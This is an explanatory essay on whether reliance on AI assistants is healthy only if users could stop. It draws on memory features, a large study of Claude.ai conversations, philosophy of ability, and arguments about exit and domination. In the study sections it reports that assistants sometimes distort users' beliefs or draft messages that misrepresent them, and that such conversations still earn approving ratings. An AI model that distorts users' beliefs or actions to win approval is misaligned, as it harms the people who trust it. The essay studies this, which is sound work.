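# Reversibility and exit as a test for healthy reliance on AI assistants

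## Relying on an assistant and being able to stop

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. People use assistants for work, advice and company, and many come to rely on one, meaning they regularly let it do or decide something and act on the result. Such reliance is neither good nor bad in itself. Under one proposal, the exit test, reliance is healthy only if the person could stop using the assistant and manage without it.

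A hypothetical freelance bookkeeper has about twenty small-business clients. She first asked an assistant to tidy up her letters to clients who were late with their receipts. Two years later, it drafts nearly all of her letters. She asks it whether a client can deduct a home office, or how to treat a van bought on credit, and she usually files returns based on the answer. Lately she also asks it about decisions of her own, such as whether to drop a difficult client and what to say to a sister who owes her money. Most weeks this goes well. Her letters are clearer and she finishes work earlier. Someone applying the exit test would set these benefits aside and ask whether she could switch to another assistant, or use none, and still run her practice and her life tolerably well.

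The test is appealing because it does not penalize heavy use. The bookkeeper can consult the assistant forty times a day and still pass, and nobody has to decide how many hours or questions are too many. People already reason this way about alcohol, painkillers and bad jobs, where "I could stop if I wanted to" is the standard reassurance and others worry most when it turns out to be false. Being able to leave also matters for bargaining power, because a bookkeeper who cannot leave has to accept any change the provider makes to the price, quality or terms of the service.

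Read strictly, the words "only if" make the exit test a necessary condition for healthy reliance, not a sufficient one. If the bookkeeper could not stop relying on the assistant, her reliance is unhealthy, but it doesn't follow that her reliance is healthy if she could stop. A trial balance, which lists all accounts to check that total debits equal total credits, has the same limit. If the totals differ, the books contain an error, but equal totals don't prove the books are correct, because an entry in the wrong account leaves the totals equal.

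### What an assistant stores about its user

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works with the text it receives, so a provider that wants continuity has to store information about the user and add the relevant parts to later conversations, which providers call memory.

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in stages, according to its 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept "saved memories", short notes that it wrote during a conversation, usually after a cue such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore. These notes went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that collects useful details from past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version relies far more on this process and updates what it has stored as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

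Memory can make an assistant's answers more useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the flash trigger that matches the camera, housing and flash the user already owns.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources of stored information. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system holds, but the summary is incomplete. Removing a fact can take several steps, because deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it. Most regular users probably have some information stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT data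 donated by 80 people, who were entitled to copies under European privacy law, and found stored memories for 65 of them.

After two years, the bookkeeper's assistant can draw on details such as which clients pay late, how formal she is with each of them, and the history of her quarrel with her sister. If she switched to another assistant, she could take some of this with her, since Anthropic, for one, lets users export Claude's memory and import memories from other providers. If she gave up assistants altogether, she would have to rebuild it from her own notes and recollection.

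### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provided the first large-scale evidence on how ordinary use of an assistant can go wrong. It analyzed 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so this is in part a company's study of its own product.

Their central concept is situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

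- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that the judgments do not reflect what the person actually values;
- their actions are misaligned with their values.

"Values" here means lasting principles, not passing preferences. The word "situational" indicates that wealth and freedom are irrelevant, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, while a deceived millionaire is not. The bookkeeper would be disempowered if the assistant convinced her that an illegal deduction was legal, if she came to judge her sister by standards she does not hold, or if she sent a letter that misrepresented her.

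A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They separately counted "actualized" cases, in which the user gave evidence of the distortion in the conversation, for instance by expressing regret or reporting that they had acted on a false belief.

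Language models analyzed the conversations, which kept the raw text private. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding help, and left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of distortion. The other four covered what Sharma and colleagues call amplifying factors, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance and dependency, and personal vulnerability. To check the ratings, a human labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, so the distinction between mild and moderate is imprecise.

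The reliance scale is the most directly relevant to the exit test. The frequencies in this table come from the summary Anthropic published with the paper, except the first, which is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Level | What the rating means | Example from the rating instructions | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant is one tool among many; the user functions normally without access | A professional prepares talking points for a pay review | About 99% |
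| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the assistant, but the user still copes | Someone who runs every important email past the assistant sends one without it and worries all day | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it and distress when it is unavailable | A parent consults it after every fight with a teenage daughter, and no longer works things out with their partner | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
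| Severe | The user cannot function without it, and other support has collapsed | Someone cannot choose lunch without an urge to ask | About 1 in 2,500 |

Sharma and colleagues examined the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Some users asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter appeared to have no working support from other people, either because they had none or because they rejected it. Most had some support with gaps, and a smaller group had plenty, so isolation does not explain every case.

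These rates are low, but they count conversations rather than users, and one heavy user may account for many of them. The raters also saw each conversation alone and were told to go by what the user explicitly said. The bookkeeper's conversation might be rated mild if she mentions fretting over a letter she sent unaided, but it would be rated none if she frets without mentioning it. Even a low rate can mean many conversations. For the hypothetical chatbot that Sharma and colleagues consider, with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,500 would mean 40,000 conversations a day with severe reliance.

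Severe potential for distortion was also rare. Anthropic found it for beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgments in 1 in 2,100 and for actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 1% of conversations on business and finance, about 3% of those on law and government, and 8% to 10% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

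### Approval and regret

Claude.ai users can rate a response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 80% of which had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than that average. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the period. The team could not say why, because the people who leave ratings and what they choose to rate may also have changed.

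Approval fell below average once users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment. Typically, they had sent messages drafted by Claude to a partner, an ex-partner or a relative, and came back upset. The summaries include phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." Such cases, called actualized distortion of actions, appeared in 0.018% of the main sample, or roughly 270 conversations. That is probably an undercount, because the method detects regret only when users return to the same conversation to express it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

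Such ratings are crude, since they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They are still a reason not to settle the matter by asking the bookkeeper whether she is happy with her assistant. The exit test is attractive partly because it involves asking her a different question.

### Capacities and outcomes

The instructions for the reliance scale closely resemble the exit test. They tell raters not to treat long conversations, frequent use or a wide range of topics as evidence of dependency, and to focus on one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" A user who would function normally without the AI is rated "none", however heavily they use it.

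Yet Sharma and colleagues do not count a high reliance rating as disempowerment. They treat reliance only as an amplifying factor, and they point out that another such factor, treating someone as an authority, is common and appropriate with doctors. Their data are consistent with this. Conversations with higher reliance ratings more often had potential for distortion, and that potential more often showed signs of being actualized. The link may look stronger than it is, because the same model rated both reliance and distortion from the same transcript. The data also don't show whether reliance leads to bad outcomes or whether people already in trouble rely more on the assistant.

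They write that disempowerment itself "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In their example, a person who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an assistant to draft a public comment. The comment misstates the person's position. The person has been disempowered, even though they could have written a faithful comment and still can. They also hold that someone can lose a skill without being disempowered.

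The bookkeeper can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. She could be able to go back to writing her own letters tomorrow and still regret a message the assistant wrote that she sent her sister the night before. Or she might no longer be able to write a decent client letter unaided, even though every letter she sends is accurate and says what she wants. In that second case, she would score high on the reliance scale without meeting the definition of disempowerment.

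The two measures overlap when someone wants to stop relying on the assistant and can't, because that is already a bad outcome. Under the study's rating instructions, regretting having become too reliant on the assistant, or continuing to return to it despite knowing one shouldn't, counts as actualized distortion of action.

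## What it means to be able to stop and manage

The bookkeeper may well believe that she could stop using her assistant whenever she wanted. Checking that belief requires settling what she would give up, what would count as managing afterwards, and how long she could take to get there. Under the exit test, a person's reliance on an assistant for a given job is healthy only if the person could stop relying on it from now on and, with an acceptable amount of time, effort and expense, do the job well enough without it.

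The words "for a given job" matter because people rely on one assistant for many things. Without the assistant, the bookkeeper might easily write her own letters, having done so for years, but not know the tax treatment of a van bought on credit. If all her reliance were judged together, a good result on letters could hide a bad one on tax.

### Four things people call stopping

When the bookkeeper says she could stop, she might have any of four actions in mind.

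| What she does | What ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes provider, moving her letters and questions to another assistant | Reliance on this company's assistant | Reliance on assistants in general |
| Goes without, doing the work alone or with a human colleague | Reliance on any assistant for that work | Chats and memories on the provider's servers, and the assistant's access to her email |
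| Withdraws data and permissions, deleting what the provider stores and disconnecting her accounts | The provider's access to her information | The reliance itself, if she keeps asking questions |
| Undoes what she did on the assistant's advice, for instance by amending tax returns | Some of the consequences | Whatever nobody can take back, such as a message her sister has read |

Exit means changing provider or going without an assistant. The other two actions often accompany it, but she can do either without leaving. She could delete every stored memory tonight and ask the assistant about her sister again tomorrow. She could also close her account and leave two years of wrong deductions uncorrected.

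The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, separates some of these choices for cloud computing. Contracts must let a departing customer choose one or more of three actions: switching to another provider, moving to their own computing equipment, or erasing their data. Moving to their own equipment is roughly like going without, since the customer gives up the outside provider. None of the three actions undoes decisions the customer made with the service's help.

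"Without the assistant" could also mean without this assistant or without any assistant. On a broad reading of the exit test, the bookkeeper passes if she could manage either by switching to a competitor or by working without an assistant. On a strict reading, she must be able to work without one. The better reading depends on what worries the person applying the test. Being able to switch addresses the worry that one company will double its price, but not the worry that she can no longer judge whether a deduction is legal.

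Partial exits are easy to mistake for complete ones. *'I'm Outta Here'* (2021), a paper in political philosophy, describes exit as an institutionally protected means of withdrawing from a relationship. If the bookkeeper stops opening the app but it can still read her email, she has only partly withdrawn from her relationship with it.

### Exit and reversibility

Exit means being able to stop using the assistant and manage without it from then on. Reversibility is the ability to restore the skills, options and circumstances a person had before relying on it, and is usually much harder to achieve. Suppose the bookkeeper gives up the assistant and pays a retired colleague to draft her letters and check her tax questions. She has exited and her practice runs well, but her own writing has not recovered, and the clients who got used to same-day replies will not go back to waiting a week.

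Sharma and colleagues give navigating by the stars as an example of a skill that a person with GPS can lose without being disempowered. That person could still give up GPS and use paper charts and a compass. This would be an exit without a return to the earlier state, and few people would object to it.

Nearly every lasting choice would fail a test that required full reversibility, since nobody can restore the circumstances they had before taking a job or moving to a new city. The exit test therefore requires only that a person be able to leave. Likewise, the exit cost consists of what a person loses *by stopping*: money, time, quality of results, stored context, relationships and distress. If the bookkeeper claimed an illegal deduction on the assistant's advice, the penalty is a harm of having relied on the assistant, but it isn't part of the exit cost because she owes it whether she stops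 or not.

Writers do not always separate reversibility from exit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with organizations and critical infrastructure, points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access needed to shut a system down but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's question is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". It proposes independent fallback systems, human staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. These would let an organization keep working after a shutdown, so they mainly secure exit. Only the retained expertise also preserves part of the earlier state.

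The two may still be connected over time. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes a theoretical model in which people find unaided work more demanding the longer AI does it for them, and feel more uncertain without AI guidance. If that is right, the bookkeeper gradually becomes less able to fall back on her old skills, and a verdict she earned in her first year with the assistant may not hold in her third. The model is a set of predictions, however, and some skills presumably decline more than others.

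### What "could" means

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. He wakes and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that Locke considers his staying voluntary, but that by Locke's definition the man is not free to leave, because he lacks the power to leave if he chooses to. A contented user of an AI assistant may likewise be unable to stop using it, and her wish to continue is no evidence either way.

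Wanting to stop is sometimes not enough. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who wanted to cut down on or give up chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. Some struggled to disengage, and many asked other people how to do it. Reddit posts can't show how common this is, since teenagers who stopped without trouble had little reason to write. The paper recommends that designers build in "ease of exit".

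The simplest philosophical account of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, is that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this view, the bookkeeper is able to stop as long as she would succeed if she tried. This analysis has two well-known problems that matter for the exit test.

One counterexample comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who imagined having a pathological aversion to small red candies. He would take one if he chose to, so the conditional analysis implies that he is able to take one. But he isn't, because the aversion prevents him from choosing. Someone who dreads sending an unchecked letter so much that she never tries is in a similar position, even if her letter would be good. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how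 young adults understand dependence on AI, described being "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI". An examiner who looked only at what such people produce once they have started would miss this difficulty.

The other problem is that even good performers sometimes fail. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses presumably still had the ability to make it. Similarly, one week without the assistant, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the bookkeeper can manage. On the philosopher Romy Jaster's "success view", a person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to. For the bookkeeper, those situations include the week before a filing deadline as well as a quiet week in summer. If she can cope only in summer, she has what philosophers call a local ability, one she can exercise only in a narrow range of conditions.

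The exit test concerns specific ability, which requires having both the skill and everything needed to use it at hand. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability. Similarly, the bookkeeper may write as well as ever, but if the only record of which clients pay late is in the assistant's memory, she cannot send the right reminders on Monday without the assistant.

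People who don't want to stop using AI are the hardest to classify. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* uses the term "preference inversion" for an advanced stage at which people experience their dependence as a preference and no longer want to do the work themselves. From outside, such a person looks just like someone who has tried both ways of working and likes one better. A strong reason to stop, such as a leak of clients' records, may reveal the difference. Someone with an ordinary preference would stop, even if reluctantly. Someone who agreed that she should stop but still didn't would have a problem of ability rather than preference.

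People can also be wrong about whether they can leave. Locke's man does not know that the door is locked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* observes, so he would overestimate his freedom if asked. The reverse mistake is to believe that an unlocked door is locked. The bookkeeper makes it if she assumes that she would lose two years of stored detail by leaving, when her provider offers an export she has never heard of. It seems reasonable to count an exit that she could find with an hour's search, and to include that hour in the effort of leaving. An exit that only a specialist could find is of little use to her. The Data Act addresses this problem for cloud customers by requiring providers to tell them which procedures and formats are available for switching, along with any known technical limitations.

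Finally, a person may assume she has an ability without having tested it. The bookkeeper's confidence rests on how she wrote letters two years ago. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms that use outside computing services for critical or important functions must have documented exit plans that are "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". A sole trader with twenty clients hardly needs a plan on that scale, but until she tries working without the assistant, she is only guessing that she could manage.

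### The test as a formula

The phrase "within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost" becomes easier to examine with symbols. Number the weeks after the person stops 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *q(t)* be how well the person functions in week *t*, and let *c(t)* be the total cost of stopping up to the start of that week. Three further quantities are standards, which someone has to choose:

- *F*, the floor, is the lowest level of functioning that counts as managing;
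- *T*, the time limit, is the last week by which the person must reach the floor;
- *C*, the ceiling, is the highest acceptable cost.

The reliance passes if, in at least one week *t* no later than *T*,

*q(t)* ≥ *F* and *c(t)* ≤ *C*.

Both conditions must hold in the same week. Because *c(t)* is a running total of losses, it never falls, so it is enough to check the first week the person reaches the floor. If that week comes after the limit, or *c(t)* is already above the ceiling, no later week can change the result.

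The formula is lenient in two ways. First, a person can pass with a single good week, which conflicts with the lesson of the golfer's putt. A stricter version would require the person to stay at or above the floor for some further period. Second, the formula doesn't limit how far *q(t)* may fall before it recovers. Someone who relies on an assistant for reminders to take heart medicine could be harmed by a first week at 60%, however well the third week goes. For jobs like that, the test needs a second, emergency level that *q(t)* must never fall below.

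Choosing what *q(t)* measures requires judgment. For client letters, it might be the number of correct letters sent each week. For companionship, it might be how often the person sees friends or how lonely they feel. The person relying on the assistant usually knows best what the job is for, so they should usually decide. If a job has several parts that can't substitute for one another, each part needs its own measure and floor, because excellent letters don't make up for unfiled returns.

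Who should set the minimum standard depends on who suffers if the work is poor. The bookkeeper may decide alone how elegant her letters have to be, but not how accurate a client's tax return has to be, because the client and the tax authority have a stake in it. European rules are correspondingly strict for financial firms, which must be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business or reducing the quality of service to their clients. The Data Act sets a more modest standard for changing cloud provider. It aims for "functional equivalence", a minimum level of functionality at which the new service gives materially comparable results for the features the two services share. Even that duty falls mainly on providers of basic infrastructure such as servers.

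The time limit should depend on how long the person can hold out, which depends on their savings, their deadlines and other people's patience. A bookkeeper who stops in June with three months' savings has a longer limit than one who stops a week before returns are due and has no savings. For cloud services, the Data Act allows 30 calendar days for the transition. The provider can extend this to as much as seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible, and the customer can extend it once. The old service keeps running throughout. A planned exit like this is much easier than an abrupt one, such as when a provider shuts down overnight, so anyone applying the test should specify which they mean.

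The ceiling depends on how much the person can bear to lose. A $700 loss would merely annoy one bookkeeper but take another's rent money, so an outsider who sets one figure for everybody will misjudge many of them. Distress and lost companionship have no obvious dollar value, and it may be better to give them separate ceilings than to convert them into money. The law can cap only some of these losses. From January 12, 2027, cloud providers covered by the Data Act may not charge customers for the switching process, but the law does not limit the hours customers themselves spend on it.

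People with a stake in the test's result should not set its standards unchecked. A provider would benefit from a low minimum standard and a generous time limit, because more of its users would pass. A determined critic could make almost any user fail by raising the minimum.

### Three baselines for the floor

A floor of 80% is only meaningful if we specify what it is 80% of. On the reliance scale that Sharma and colleagues used, a user at the mild level keeps "baseline functioning", but the scale doesn't define the baseline. It could mean at least three things.

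A person's level before relying on the assistant is the natural baseline for judging whether reliance has left them worse off than if they had never begun, but it works poorly when that level was inadequate. A man who could not write a formal letter in English before he had an assistant would pass the test if he went back to writing none. A student who has used assistants since the start of secondary school has no earlier adult level to compare against. Old levels also go out of date, since a pace of work that satisfied clients two years ago may lose them now.

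The present assisted level avoids these difficulties because it is recent and fairly easy to observe. But using it as the floor penalizes usefulness. The more an assistant improves someone's work, the further they fall when they stop using it, so only people whose assistant makes little lasting difference would pass. Setting the floor at a fraction of the present level reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a better assistant raised the bookkeeper's weekly income from $1,000 to $1,500, an 80% floor would rise from $800 to $1,200, and she could fail only because the assistant had improved.

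Peers' performance matters most where people compete, as the bookkeeper does for clients. But if most comparable bookkeepers use assistants, the peer level is also an assisted level and has the same drawback. Comparing only with peers who work unaided creates the opposite problem. If the whole profession lost its skills, the unaided average would fall, and everyone could pass while being worse at the job than bookkeepers are today.

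None of these baselines directly measures whether a person *manages* in the everyday sense of paying the rent and meeting their obligations. A minimum standard based on needs would, and it may be the fairest one for people on low incomes. But well-off people would pass it very easily, since a wealthy bookkeeper could lose half her clients and still pay her bills.

### The bookkeeper's result

The figures in this example are invented. The bookkeeper earns $1,000 a week with her AI assistant. Before she had one, she earned $800. Comparable bookkeepers, most of whom use assistants, earn $950. She gives up the assistant without replacing it. Her output drops to 60% of its present level in the first week, then recovers by ten percentage points a week. Her income changes in proportion to her output, and lost income is the only cost.

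| Week | Output, *q(t)* | Income | Income lost that week | Cost by the start of the week, *c(t)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $600 | $400 | $0 |
| 2 | 70% | $700 | $300 | $400 |
| 3 | 80% | $800 | $200 | $700 |
| 4 | 90% | $900 | $100 | $900 |
| 5 | 100% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the time limit is four weeks, the ceiling is $1,000 and the floor is 80%, which is what she earned before she had the assistant. She reaches the floor in week three at a cost of $700, so her reliance passes. If the floor were 95%, the level of her peers, and nothing else changed, her reliance would fail because she reaches only 90% by week four.

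The time limit and the ceiling matter just as much. She passes with the 95% floor if the limit is five weeks, at a cost of exactly $1,000, and fails with the 80% floor if the ceiling is $600. The result also depends on which losses count. If she works five extra hours in each of the first two weeks to keep up, and values her time at $40 an hour, counting those hours brings the cost by week three to $1,100, and she fails even with the original floor, limit and ceiling.

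A trial could show that the table is wrong about her recovery. If she regained only five points a week, she would be at 75% in week four and would fail with either floor. But no trial can settle the floor, the limit, the ceiling or the list of costs, because these are choices. Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether her reliance is healthy, because one compares her with her former self and the other with her competitors. "She could stop if she wanted to" leaves all these choices unstated. A claim that someone could dispute would be something like "She could go without the assistant for her client work and be back to 80% of her present income by the third week, having lost $700."

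## Arguments for making exit a condition

The bookkeeper's letters are good, she finishes work early, and she has no wish to stop using the assistant, so it is not obvious why her reliance would be unhealthy if she couldn't stop. The case for the exit test rests on four arguments, all older than AI assistants. The possibility of leaving may give a provider a reason to treat its users well, free users from another's power, keep their agreement to the arrangement valid, or protect them if the service disappears.

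Not all the arguments require the same kind of exit. A bookkeeper who could quickly switch to a rival assistant, but could not write a letter without one, has most of what the arguments about treatment and power require. She would still have nothing to fall back on if every assistant became unavailable.

### Discipline by the threat of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what happens when a firm or other organization gets worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit. They can also stay and press for improvement by complaining, voting or negotiating, which he called voice. Applied to assistants, the argument from exit has four steps:

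1. The provider loses something it values, such as subscription income, when users leave.
2. Users leave when the service gets worse, as long as leaving doesn't cost them too much.
3. The provider notices the departures and can find and correct the cause.
4. A provider whose users can leave therefore has a reason to treat them well, and this reason weakens as leaving gets harder.

The exit test also assumes that relying on a company is unhealthy if the company has no reason to worry about users leaving. That is a claim about risk, since such a company might still treat its users well because the law requires it or because its managers are decent people.

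The second step is weaker than it looks, because users leave when they *think* the service has got worse. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai users gave potentially distorting conversations higher ratings than average. If people choose providers the same way, competition could reward the distortion.

The argument also depends on many users being able to leave, because a company with millions of subscribers won't change its service to keep one bookkeeper. Other users' readiness to leave protects her, even if she is stuck, as long as everyone gets the same service. That protection fails if the provider can tell who is stuck and treat them worse, for instance by offering discounts only to users who start to cancel. Market discipline is therefore a reason to want enough users to be able to leave, and only indirectly a reason to test whether each user can.

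Hirschman himself raised the best-known objection. He noticed that the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the railway's managers, who could count on public money, did not much mind losing them. He saw the same pattern when wealthier families left public schools for private ones. Easy exit can remove the people whose complaints would have improved the service for everyone else. For example, an accountant who catches an assistant misstating a depreciation rule may switch to a competitor, leaving behind the users who didn't notice the error.

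There is some evidence that people complain more where leaving is hard. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) compared the tweets that customers sent to major US airlines with the airlines' punctuality. Tweets increased when punctuality got worse, especially where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers in those markets, though the study doesn't show that these customers got better service. Exit still matters in the paper's model, which treats voice as a relational contract, an informal bargain that both sides keep because they value future dealings. An airline has such dealings to lose only if its passengers might fly with someone else or stay at home.

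Beard, Macher and Mayo write in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* that theory alone does not settle whether competition brings more complaints or fewer. But their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

One reply comes from a less famous part of Hirschman's own book. In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Taylor (2017) points out that Hirschman also thought complaints work best when the person complaining could leave. An abused wife, for example, is more likely to talk back to her husband if divorce is a real option. Taylor argues that making exit easier at first harms the most vulnerable, because better-off people leave and stop complaining on everyone's behalf, but later helps the vulnerable once they too can leave or credibly threaten to. Taylor therefore recommends that governments "double down" on exit by giving the people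 who find it hardest the means to leave, such as better information, relocation vouchers or a basic income. For assistants, the equivalent might be free help with moving stored context for users who would struggle to export it themselves.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article about governments and public services, describes a similar dip but is much less hopeful about getting past it. Governments respond when citizens can leave very easily. They also respond when citizens cannot leave, because then everyone affected has a reason to organize. Between these extremes, leaving is too hard for most people, but staying is bearable enough that few of them protest. Making exit somewhat easier can then weaken complaint without creating a serious threat to leave.

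Users of assistants could well be in this middle range if they have a few providers to choose from and switching takes a weekend. They may also have more trouble organizing than the parents at a school, since they don't know one another and each sees only their own conversations. Moderately easy exit is therefore a poor substitute for very easy exit, and a provider that makes leaving slightly easier may not become more responsive.

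Users put pressure on a provider mostly by being able to switch to another one. A bookkeeper with twenty clients waiting for their returns could threaten to stop using an assistant altogether, but she would have trouble making that threat credible.

### Power over people who cannot afford to leave

Republican political philosophers would see a problem even if the provider treated the bookkeeper impeccably and always would. The discipline argument offers no reason for concern in that case. The republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, holds that a slave is unfree even if his master never gives him an order, because the master could start tomorrow. The slave will also watch his master's moods and flatter him, so the master's power shapes his life even without interference.

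Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) helped revive the tradition, calls this condition domination. A person is dominated when someone else has a power to interfere in their life that they cannot effectively control, even if the other party never uses that power or uses it kindly.

The argument for exit has three premises. The first is that the provider has power over the user. It can raise the price, retire the model that writes letters the way she likes them, change what the assistant remembers, or close her account, often without asking her. The second is that she cannot easily leave, since the provider would have little power over her if she could. The third is that living under such power is bad in itself. If all three are true, her reliance is unhealthy even when nothing goes wrong.

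Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) makes the premise about escape more precise. In it, Lovett argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over them. On this account, the more they would lose by leaving, the more dependent they are, so a bookkeeper who would lose $7,000 is more dependent than one who would lose $700. Dependency in this sense is the same as exit cost, and the ceiling in the exit test marks the point at which it becomes too great.

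Taylor argues, following Adam Smith, that markets can reduce this kind of dependency. Smith observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not "absolutely dependent" on any one of them. The bookkeeper has this protection with her twenty clients, but not with her only assistant. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), Taylor claims that competition restrains market power and "in the limit, even eradicates" it.

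Taylor thinks exit fully restrains power only if it is legal and affordable and the potential abuser loses something by it. The exit test covers only how hard it is for the user to leave. Someone on a free plan might pass it easily and be able to escape a bad provider, but they can't influence the provider if it loses nothing, or even saves money, when they go.

Dependency can also matter long before anyone wants to leave. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a man who uses a private browser window to shop for an engagement ring, because otherwise ads for rings might appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behavior to suit an advertising system he can't control. Hamilton admits that the stakes are small, but they would be larger if the bookkeeper stopped asking about a client's odd invoices for fear that the provider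 might close her account.

To a republican, an exit that the provider can remove at will is worth little. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Pettit wrote that freedom requires open doors but also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty. A company that offers an export tool but can withdraw it next month is such a doorkeeper. The bookkeeper is more secure if the law guarantees the export.

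#### Can leaving one company end the domination?

Radical republicans, many of whom draw on nineteenth-century labor reformers, think this focus on leaving misses much of the problem. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), Alex Gourevitch argues that people who own no productive property can leave any particular employer but then have to work for another. They are unfree because of how society distributes property, and a basic income that lets them quit would not change that distribution.

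For platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber, the argument is that a few companies control the data, expertise and computing power any rival would need. Platforms also become more useful as more people join them, which favors the largest ones. Governments depend on them too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments built contact-tracing apps on technology from Google and Apple, so even a person who had closed all their accounts could still end up using that technology through a public service. If the bookkeeper is choosing between three assistants that keep similar records on similar terms, switching may change little except which company has power over her.

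Radical republicans also point to habit. The political theorist Michael Thompson uses the term "constitutive domination" for a power to shape the norms and values by which people judge their own situation. Users who have clicked through hundreds of consent notices may come to take the terms for granted. A company with this power does not need to stop users from leaving, because few will think of it. For these reasons, radical republicans prefer to regulate large platforms like public utilities and to support alternatives that the public owns or runs.

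Lovett argues that structures cannot dominate by themselves, using the example of an island where a few masters own many slaves, then repent and sail away. The former slaves may still be hungry and poor, but nobody has power over them anymore, so in Lovett's view their domination has ended. By the same reasoning, a badly organized market can harm the bookkeeper without dominating her, because domination requires somebody in particular who could interfere. The two views can be combined, since the structure of a market may give a company power over its users. But they lead to different remedies, and a user's right to leave one company does much more for her on Lovett's view than on Gourevitch's.

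Leaving helps even less against systems that people never chose. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) discusses AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, where decisions affect what Maas calls basic liberties, the things people need to function as equals in society. Someone who doesn't get the health care they need, for example, may be unable to find a job. Explanations would help people challenge such decisions but would not be enough, because a dictator who explains every decree is still a dictator. Maas concludes that citizens need "participation teeth", meaning legal rights that force developers and the organizations using these systems to take their input into account.

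Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation and argues that the resulting domination extends to everyone living in a modern digital society. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas's dissertation, adds that developers also dominate through the way decision-making power is distributed and through the technical limits of the systems. The bookkeeper could cancel all her subscriptions and still have a bank's AI system assess her next loan. Hamilton similarly argues that people who delete their social media accounts still live under politicians and laws that other users' feeds helped put in place.

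These are convincing objections to treating exit as a *cure* for domination, but the exit test rests on the smaller claim that reliance without exit is unhealthy. That can be true even if exit leaves other domination in place. Maas's remedy is a greater threat to the test, because if legal rights and a share in decisions can give people control over a power they cannot escape, then exit is only one way to avoid domination. Pettit already thinks that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, even though few of them can afford to emigrate.

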